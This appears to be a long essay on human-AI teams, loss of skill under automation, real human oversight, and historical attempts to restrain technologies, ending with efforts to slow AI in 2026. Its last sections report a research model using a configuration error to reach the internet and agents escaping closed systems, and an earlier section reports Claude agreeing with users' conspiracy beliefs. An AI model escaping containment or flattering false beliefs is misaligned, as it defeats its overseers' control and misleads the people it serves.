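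### Faster signals and slower judgement

Communication is only part of making a decision. Suppose the person in the earlier example spends two of the five hours of judgement reading and writing, and the other three thinking. An implant that made reading and writing instantaneous would cut the whole task from about six hours to four, but a competitor that relied on machines alone would still finish in one.

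Even this may overstate the implant's benefit. People often think while they read and discover mistakes while they write, so someone who received a report instantly might need longer to think about it afterwards. She might also receive more reports than she could properly consider, as in the control room with too many alarms.

For a person to keep up with the machine, the implant would have to do some of the thinking too. Kurzweil accepts this in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that biological intelligence stays roughly the same while the machine part grows exponentially, so the machine part would make up most of a person's intelligence by the 2030s. If it did 99% of the thinking, the person might be as fast as any competitor. But most of her judgements would then come from the machine, so she would still have the problem of keeping control of it.

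A small biological part could still direct a large machine part, as a person directs a heating system by setting a thermostat. It would need to set goals that the machine part couldn't alter, and to recognise when the machine part was failing to meet them. Results from current implants don't show whether this is possible, because the implants carry out simple intentions, such as moving a cursor, and the user can see at once whether the implant has worked.

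### Whose goals a merged person would have

Suppose a woman who cares about her family and her town receives an implant that does most of her thinking. Ten years later she cares mainly about mathematics and says she is glad of the change. She may have learned something that her earlier self would have welcomed, or the machine may have altered her preferences. We can't tell from her approval which happened, because the change affected the judgement she uses to evaluate it.

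People's goals change without implants too. Few adults want what they wanted at six, and nobody says the child has lost control. But a child's values change slowly, among other people who can notice and object, and usually no single company designs the process. If Clark and Chalmers are right that someone's tools can be part of her self, altering her implant could be as serious as altering her brain. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as wrong as interfering with the person.

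Vinge doubted that even a successful merger would preserve the original person for long. He reasoned that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and he wondered what sympathy a much greater mind could have for the one it had once been. He also imagined minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, which would make it hard to say whose goals had survived. These are speculations about beings that don't exist, but they show why advocates of merging need to establish that a merged person would remain loyal to her earlier goals once she could change them.

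Even if her goals survived, they might not be good for anyone else. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer path than building AI, but he concluded that he couldn't promise this. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplification could create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has given people a deadly view of competition, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. If only a few thousand people could afford the best implants, they might keep control of technology while everyone else lost it.

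The person with the implant also depends on the company that supplies it. Second Sight, an American company, sold retinal implants that gave some blind people limited vision. It stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the following year. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that more than 350 people had received the implants, which were by then obsolete. Users whose implants failed could no longer count on the company to repair them.

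## What studies of people working with machines have found

Most people who work with machines do it through a screen, not an implant, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well this works. The experiments bear on three outcomes that are easy to confuse, though a person could have any one without the other two. Suppose a doctor reads scans with an AI system. If she finds more tumours than before, her performance has improved. If she can still find them when the system is down, she has kept her skill. She has real power to overrule the system if she can tell when it is wrong, has time to act and works in a hospital that follows her decision.

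### Comparing teams with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only those that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

Teams of people and machines did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever partner was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations so that they could combine different kinds of scores, such as accuracy and ratings of quality. The average team scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below the better partner. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 74% of people working alone, but only about 41% of the better partner's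 results alone.

In one experiment, people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people saw the AI's advice and were free to overrule it, they were right 69% of the time. The advice helped them a lot, but they still did worse than the AI alone. Because a review is either fake or real, rejecting the AI's answer either corrects a mistake or creates one. In every 100 reviews, people must therefore have created four more mistakes than they corrected by overruling the AI.

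The same researchers also tested people on photographs of birds, with an AI that was again 73% accurate. People alone scored 81%, and people working with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Across all the experiments, teams outperformed both partners by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Because machines tend to improve, these results weaken the case that partnership will keep people useful.

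The kind of task mattered too. Teams fell 0.27 short of the better partner when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis, but beat that partner by 0.19 when it was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image. This difference is statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks could be chance, since only 34 comparisons involved them. Vaccaro and colleagues think the division of labour explains the difference. Someone who writes a report with AI can supply the main idea and leave the routine passages to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, both partners made the whole decision before the person had the final say. Only three experiments gave each partner its own part of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether this helps.

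The experiments may also have been unfair to people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that most of the experiments did not help people learn, for example by telling them whether their answers were right. Without such feedback, it is hard to learn when to trust the machine. Teams tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone if people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, and to do worse than the better of the two if they got explanations without feedback. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible. But the pattern makes sense, because people need to be able to check a persuasive explanation to benefit from it.

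### Newer models

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone released an update in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI, which their first analysis had hardly covered. It combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone, so the main result has held. The second figure is less certain than the first because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. When eight unusual experiments are left out, teams are still 0.20 worse.

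In the new data, teams of people and AI outperformed people working alone mainly on decision tasks, where AI alone did much better than people. On creative tasks, AI alone and people alone performed about equally. Teams that divided the work did better than teams that didn't, though the analysis can't show that dividing it was the cause.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this update, including screening 15,495 records and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI model from another company checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, but a sample of that size can't rule out errors in as many as 10% of papers. The update also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take months or years to publish, so readers can probably learn little from it about the strongest models of 2026.

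### Chess

Chess has a longer record of people working with machines than almost any other activity. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, and the next year he played with a computer as his partner, hoping to produce the best chess ever played. His opponent, Veselin Topalov, also had a computer, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Kasparov's skill at calculating counted for much less when both players had a machine to check their calculations.

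In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. A strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. But the winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who were skilled at getting their machines to analyze the right positions deeply. Collins reports in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* that Kasparov concluded a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong player with a machine and a worse one.

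*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that human-computer teams, or "centaurs", beat the best people and the best machines in these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The players said they had worked out where they were better than their program, even though it was stronger overall. People therefore kept contributing for about a decade after a machine beat the world champion.

A simple calculation shows how the same person can go from helping to doing harm as the machine improves. Suppose she reviews every move a chess engine proposes. She catches half of its mistakes and plays good moves instead, but she also replaces 0.5% of its good moves with bad ones.

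| Engine's mistakes in 10,000 moves | Mistakes she corrects | Good moves she spoils | Mistakes by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 49 | 149 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 55 |

She removes a quarter of the first engine's mistakes. With the third engine, the team makes more than five times as many mistakes as the engine would alone, although her judgement is no worse. To keep helping, she would have to overrule each engine less often than the last, and only when she was almost certain.

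It is hard to tell when one partner in a human-machine team has an advantage over the other. *Modeling the Centaur* describes a simulated team of a strong chess engine and a program that imitates human play. A chess expert could identify only a small part of the advantages each had over the other, and more expertise soon stopped helping.

Chess engines have improved so much since 2008 that a program on a phone can now beat any person. The international correspondence chess federation lets players use engines, and the best players draw nearly all their games, so a person's contribution rarely decides one. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, concludes that people can still contribute in other ways as engines improve. For example, a player might choose which positions several engines should study. Kasparov thinks machines will be better than people at chess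 for the rest of history, and calls the period of real competition between them "a tiny dot on the historical timeline".

Chess is a hard case for people because its rules never change, so machines can practise endlessly on exactly the right problem, which they can't do in politics or medicine. It is an easy case in another way, because the rules also fix what counts as winning. Chess therefore shows how long people can improve a machine's results, but not whether they can keep choosing what the machine is for.

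### The ironies of automation

In chess the person's skill stayed the same while the machine improved. A person who supervises a machine can also lose skill, because the machine does the work that used to keep her in practice. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave the operators to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. Usually this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gets out of practice, yet she has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and she needs more skill than usual. Watching is also hard, because people can't stay alert for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost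 nothing happens.

Operators get less practice as control systems improve. If a plant has 50 faults a year and its control system handles 49 of them, the operator practises on one fault a year. If a better system handles 499 out of every 500, she practises on one every ten years. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. She found it ironic that the most reliable systems, which need people least often, may need the most spending on training.

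In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

Organisations can counter this with practice. Airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Some airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, which gives screeners practice and lets supervisors measure how alert they are. But practice takes time and money and has no visible benefit on an ordinary day, so a firm under pressure from competitors may cut it.

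### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known test of whether AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera passes them. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials. Doctors in those trials found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it.

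Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Zhou summarises, examined how well doctors performed without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

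This is a large fall, but the AI may not have caused it. The patients differed between the two periods the researchers compared. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou notes that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could make a big difference. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change.

Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) gives a detection rate of 25.3% in 734 colonoscopies with AI, which is lower than the rate before the centres had AI. The doctors may have become less attentive even with its help. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed, since the study counted 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period and 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may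 lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

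| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. In both groups, the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. However, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. And the AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

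Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any lapse among the Norwegians may have worn off. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms didn't decline over three years, though the doctors' added experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

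There is therefore little evidence so far that AI permanently damages doctors' skills, and weak evidence that doctors do worse without it while they are used to working with it. Even a temporary lapse would be a problem for supervision, because people who supervise a machine work with it every day and so stay used to it.

### Handing judgement to chatbots

A colonoscopy has a right answer that a laboratory can usually confirm, but people also ask chatbots questions whose answers depend on their own values, such as whether to leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

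The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation may distort a person's beliefs about reality, the person may let the AI make moral judgements for them, or they may hand over to the AI actions that ought to express their own values. A Claude model rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, involving distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

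Some users asked Claude for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, often more than 50 times in one conversation, and seemed to send them almost unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude agreed with people who believed that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. The researchers found that Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing with what users already thought than by inventing false information.

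Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. AI companies train their models on people's preferences, so they could make this problem worse by giving people what they like. Among conversations that users rated, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed.

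The study has much better evidence of what people asked for than of what they did afterwards. Signs that someone had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions at odds with a user's own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't go back to tell it. The ratings are also rough. The model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this is not a demanding test. The study also has no comparison with people who got their advice from friends, some of whom would also have agreed with everything they were told.

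### Real power to overrule

Sharma and colleagues don't count every loss of skill as a loss of power. A sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where she wants. This is true as long as the signal is available and she can tell if it is wrong. If someone sends her a false signal, she would need the old skill to notice.

It is easy to give people the formal power to overrule a machine. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person made the final decision. Manheim and Homewood argue that a person provides real oversight only if she understands the system's inputs and outputs and how its parts affect each other, and can use this understanding quickly enough. A clerk who has to approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

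An employee who checks a machine's advice also needs to be able to disagree with it safely. If she rejects the advice and turns out to be wrong, she may have to explain herself to her manager, whereas a volunteer in an experiment loses little by rejecting it. If she follows bad advice, she can blame the machine, so her safest choice may be to approve everything.

An employer can't tell from performance figures whether a clerk checks a machine's recommendations or approves them all. If the machine is excellent, a clerk who examines each case carefully and agrees with it will get the same results as one who approves everything. The employer could tell them apart by inserting some deliberately wrong recommendations, as airports insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans, and counting how many each clerk rejects. It would also have to check whether anyone acts on the rejections.

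### From the laboratory to society

Most of these experiments are short, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 estimates don't establish what happens to learning or skill in the long run. Bainbridge's warning about the next generation of operators concerns changes over decades, which an experiment lasting an afternoon can't test.

The experimenter also chooses the goal and usually knows the right answer, so it is clear who did better. A city that uses AI to decide where to build schools has no list of right answers, and its residents disagree about what the schools are for. Participants in an experiment also seldom affect each other, so one who accepts bad advice doesn't harm the rest. If most of a country's banks accept the same bad advice, they may fail together.

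In these studies, the experimenter also decides that the person stays in the team. A firm can remove her, and it has a reason to if the machine does better alone, regardless of how much time she takes. Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI on its own. If those teams work faster, they could win even if what they produce fits people's values less well. Their success could then reduce people's influence over what an economy produces.

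Laboratory results could also understate how well people can work with AI. Participants are often using the AI for the first time and following a procedure they can't change. An organisation can spend years working out how to divide tasks between people and machines, as the chess amateurs did on a small scale.

Following organisations for years would give better evidence. Researchers could switch the machines off on random days to see what people can still do, and record how often managers reverse a machine's decisions and whether the reversals last. Such studies would be slow, as even the Norwegian trial, which followed 13 doctors through one task, took more than three and a half years.

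## How institutions have slowed, redirected or failed to stop technologies

By the time a long study shows what a technology does to people, they may no longer be able to manage without it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time they know enough, they have built factories, careers and habits around it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by then "control has become costly and slow".

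In 1900 a city could have planned its growth without cars, but nobody had seen a motorway traffic jam or smog from exhaust fumes. By 1960 people had seen both, but many lived in suburbs they could leave only by car.

### Making mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem, so he advised people to assume that some of their decisions would be wrong and to prefer technologies that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them at low cost. This usually means choosing many small units over a few large ones and keeping several options open.

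Suppose a city expects to need more electricity. A large power station costs 5 billion, and the city can't cancel the contract. A hundred small generators with the same total output cost 6 billion, and the city can buy ten a year. If demand still hasn't grown after three years, the city has wasted 5 billion on the large station or 1.8 billion on the small generators. If the forecast was right, the small generators have cost an extra 1 billion. They are the better choice if the chance of a wrong forecast is above about 24%.

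Collingridge also explained why people often choose inflexible technologies anyway. In what he called the "hedging circle", planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, people get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, and the growth seems to confirm the forecast. Competition can also narrow the choice, because rivals pursuing the same design try to improve it and stop looking for alternatives.

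Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could get real influence over it. His advice also helps only with mistakes that people can survive and undo. An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy. Collingridge thought people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps, but a government may find this hard if it expects a rival to take such a decision first.

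### When the dilemma is weaker

*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews four decades of experience and finds that the dilemma is real but often manageable. One reason is that a new technology may do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of engine may emit the same gases as the old one, which regulators already know how to measure and limit. In such cases, controls usually came late but caught up. The slowest and most bitter disputes followed the discovery of a new cause of harm, such as acid rain. Parson therefore expects a newly discovered cause of harm to predict delay better than a new technology does.

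Strong control can also make up for weak knowledge. Engineers can't calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but a country has few reactors, and competent organisations can run them with several layers of protection. Parson considers the safety record of civil nuclear power a success. He cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from Chernobyl, and an estimate that American coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 in 2010 alone. He admits that a few decades may be too short to show that people have rare disasters under control.

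Parson counts AI among the hard cases because the term covers many different activities. A rule about "AI" may restrict harmless programs and miss dangerous ones. AI's effects also depend heavily on what people decide to do with it.

### Five attempts at restraint

The table compares five well-known cases, counting time from a prominent warning in each. Other starting dates are possible; for example, scientists had known the basic mechanism of climate change since the nineteenth century.

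| Technology | Warning | Effective action | Producers | Substitutes | Ways to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | Treaty after 13 years; rich countries ended nearly all production after 22 | About twenty companies | Practical within about a decade | Trade figures, air samples |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Pause after 1 year; American rules after 3 | Dozens of laboratories | Safer experiments | Conditions on grants, colleagues |
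| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Treaty against their spread after 25 years; deep cuts after more than 40 | A few states | Protection by an ally | Inspectors, satellites |
| Leaded petrol | 1924 | American cuts after about 50 years; worldwide end after 97 | A handful of companies | Ethanol, better refining | Tests of fuel and blood |
| Fossil fuels | 1979 | Not enough so far | Thousands of companies, billions of users | Expensive until the 2010s | Fuel statistics, satellites |

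In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this for years, but the United States banned the gases from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve production. They tightened it as substitutes improved.

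The treaty also addressed the temptation to profit while others hold back, which leads fishing fleets to break agreements. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer members with their costs. Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

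Biologists restrained themselves much faster. In 1973 some of them raised concerns about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and they did. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, such as using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

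The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Parson thinks restraint was easier because scientists depended on public money and belonged to a small, closely connected group. They also gave up little, since the pause lasted only about seven months and they expected to resume their experiments. Even so, Science magazine reported in 1977 that researchers in San Francisco had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the institutes approved it.

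Nuclear arms control took longer and remains incomplete. Scientists who worked on the first atomic bomb warned in 1945 of an arms race, but the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has probably limited the number of nuclear states. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, and there are nine today. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

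In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe what preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has required, including a permanent inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These controls were enforceable partly because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. Advanced chips are a partial bottleneck, but Kapoor and Narayanan think export controls on them do little to keep dangerous abilities out of general use.

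### Why leaded petrol lasted so long

In 1923 American companies began selling petrol with a lead additive that stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after handling the additive at a New Jersey refinery. A government committee decided in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research, but for decades the industry paid for most of it.

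Collingridge named the "Kehoe problem" after Robert Kehoe, the leading expert on lead in the environment in the 1930s, who also advised the manufacturer of the lead additive in petrol. Genus and Stirling explain that the threshold for safe exposure based on Kehoe's findings was wrong. When so few experts dominate a field, there may be nobody able to notice their mistakes.

The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new pollution limits. The average blood lead level in Americans fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

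Leaded petrol and CFCs are unusually similar cases. The engineer Thomas Midgley helped to develop both while working for General Motors, and DuPont manufactured both. Each had few producers and workable substitutes, and officials could test for each. Yet the first important American restrictions on CFCs came four years after Molina and Rowland's warning, while those on leaded petrol came about fifty years after the deaths in New Jersey. Having few producers and good substitutes is therefore not enough to ensure quick restrictions. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Molina and Rowland worked at a university, independently of the manufacturers, and that by 1974 the United States had an environmental agency that could act on their findings.

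Fossil fuels had many producers and, for a long time, no cheap substitutes. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. According to Parson, interests opposed to controls manufactured most of the supposed scientific controversy over climate change. Governments have had more success redirecting technology. Germany and other countries guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from about 2000, which helped manufacturers expand, and the price of solar panels fell by around 90% in the 2010s.

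### Learning from famous cases

These are famous cases, and people remember some attempts at restraint better than others. Suppose governments try to restrain 100 technologies and succeed with 20. If historians write about 15 of the successes and 5 of the failures, a reader will think restraint works 75% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. The bias can also go the other way. If a regulator quietly refuses to license a dangerous product, nobody gets hurt, so the refusal is unlikely to become famous.

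In a 1996 article, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may comply with most treaties because those treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. Governments may have agreed to ban CFCs because a ban was fairly cheap. If so, the treaty's success is weak evidence that they could agree to give up something they valued more.

It is also hard to know what restraint prevented. Recombinant DNA turned out to be safer than some biologists had feared, so the pause may not have averted anything. Parson accepts that scientists may have been lucky when they went ahead. The case is therefore weak evidence that researchers can prevent a disaster, though it is good evidence that they can stop for several months.

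Five cases are enough to show that restraint can work, but they can't show how much each feature matters, particularly since several features tend to occur together. A better study would choose technologies by their features before looking at what happened to them.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

All the successful cases except recombinant DNA took more than a decade. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions will have about that long, or longer, to adapt to AI. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects on society will unfold over decades, as electricity's did, not that AI is unimportant.

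Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes four stages in the spread of a technology. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage takes time and depends on lessons from the others. For example, a program for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but it missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Many people can also adopt a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

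*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the two researchers' main claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This gives firms, regulators and courts many chances to shape the result. The researchers think this would hold even if AI learned to improve its own design, because a better design doesn't remove outside limits such as safety rules, slow organisations or the need for real-world experience.

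The main objection is that AI can develop inside a laboratory much faster than it spreads outside. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, took about three hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars have taken two decades because they have to learn on real roads. If AI research is more like chess than driving, AI companies could build very powerful systems while most other firms are still learning to use old ones.

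If a laboratory produces a new generation of AI every four months and an ordinary firm takes three years to adopt one, the firm is nine generations behind. Slow adoption protects the firm from sudden change, but regulators who learn from its experience are learning about systems nine generations old. The time gained by slow adoption is useful only if those lessons still apply to the newest systems.

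A system can also do harm before anyone adopts it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of OpenAI's own tests. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that risks arise only at deployment, unless "deployment" includes a company's internal use. Criminals are another exception because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

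They recommend countering attackers through resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that programs for finding security flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years and are freely available. Attackers can use these programs, but defenders know their own systems better and have used the same programs to repair those systems. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the buyer used AI. They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that American government has been bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

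In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote the spread of AI. These aims can conflict. If slow adoption gives institutions time, helping AI spread leaves them with less. But faster adoption also gives them experience, so the advice makes most sense for uses where mistakes are small and easy to correct.

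### Developing protection first

Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Suppose people will be able to engineer a deadly virus in five years but will need seven to develop a way to stop it. Developing the protection two years sooner, or delaying the virus by two years, would prevent those two years of exposure.

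Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a version of this idea in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He recommends work on technologies such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people check claims. He favours decentralisation because a central authority strong enough to protect everyone might also oppress them.

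This approach avoids some of the difficulties of a ban. A country that develops better air filters loses nothing if its rivals refuse to do the same, and nobody needs to inspect foreign laboratories. But companies tend to invest too little in protection, because someone who doesn't catch a disease also protects people who paid nothing, so governments would probably have to provide much of the money.

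It is often hard to tell in advance which technologies will protect people. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, and research on vaccines may show how to make a virus more dangerous. Funders face Collingridge's dilemma again because they must choose what to fund before they know how people will use the results. The choice is easier for technologies that are hard to turn into weapons, such as air filters.

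Buterin accepts that protection may not be ready in time. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested that governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them run only if several international bodies gave their approval every week. The system would be easy to reverse, which fits Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions, but the world's main chipmakers and governments would have to agree to it beforehand.

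### Slowing AI in 2026

In 2026 companies and governments tried several ways of controlling the pace of AI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops a pledge to pause | Withdrawn promise | Anthropic |
| July | The EU postpones duties for high-risk AI | Change in law | EU legislators |
| August | The EU can enforce its rules for general-purpose models | Legal power | EU legislators |
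| September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | Change in behaviour | OpenAI, which resumed after 11 days |
| September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Promise | Any of the companies |
| November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | Change in behaviour | Anthropic |

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is what we would expect if competition makes it hard for a company to pause alone. A company can also easily withdraw a promise it made to itself, since nobody else has to agree.

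After the attack on Hugging Face, AI companies held back some of their most advanced work during the summer. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race in which every driver slows down behind a safety car. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. Racing drivers can safely slow down because the rules forbid overtaking.

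On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, but OpenAI soon had to make a harder decision.

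Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed systems. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

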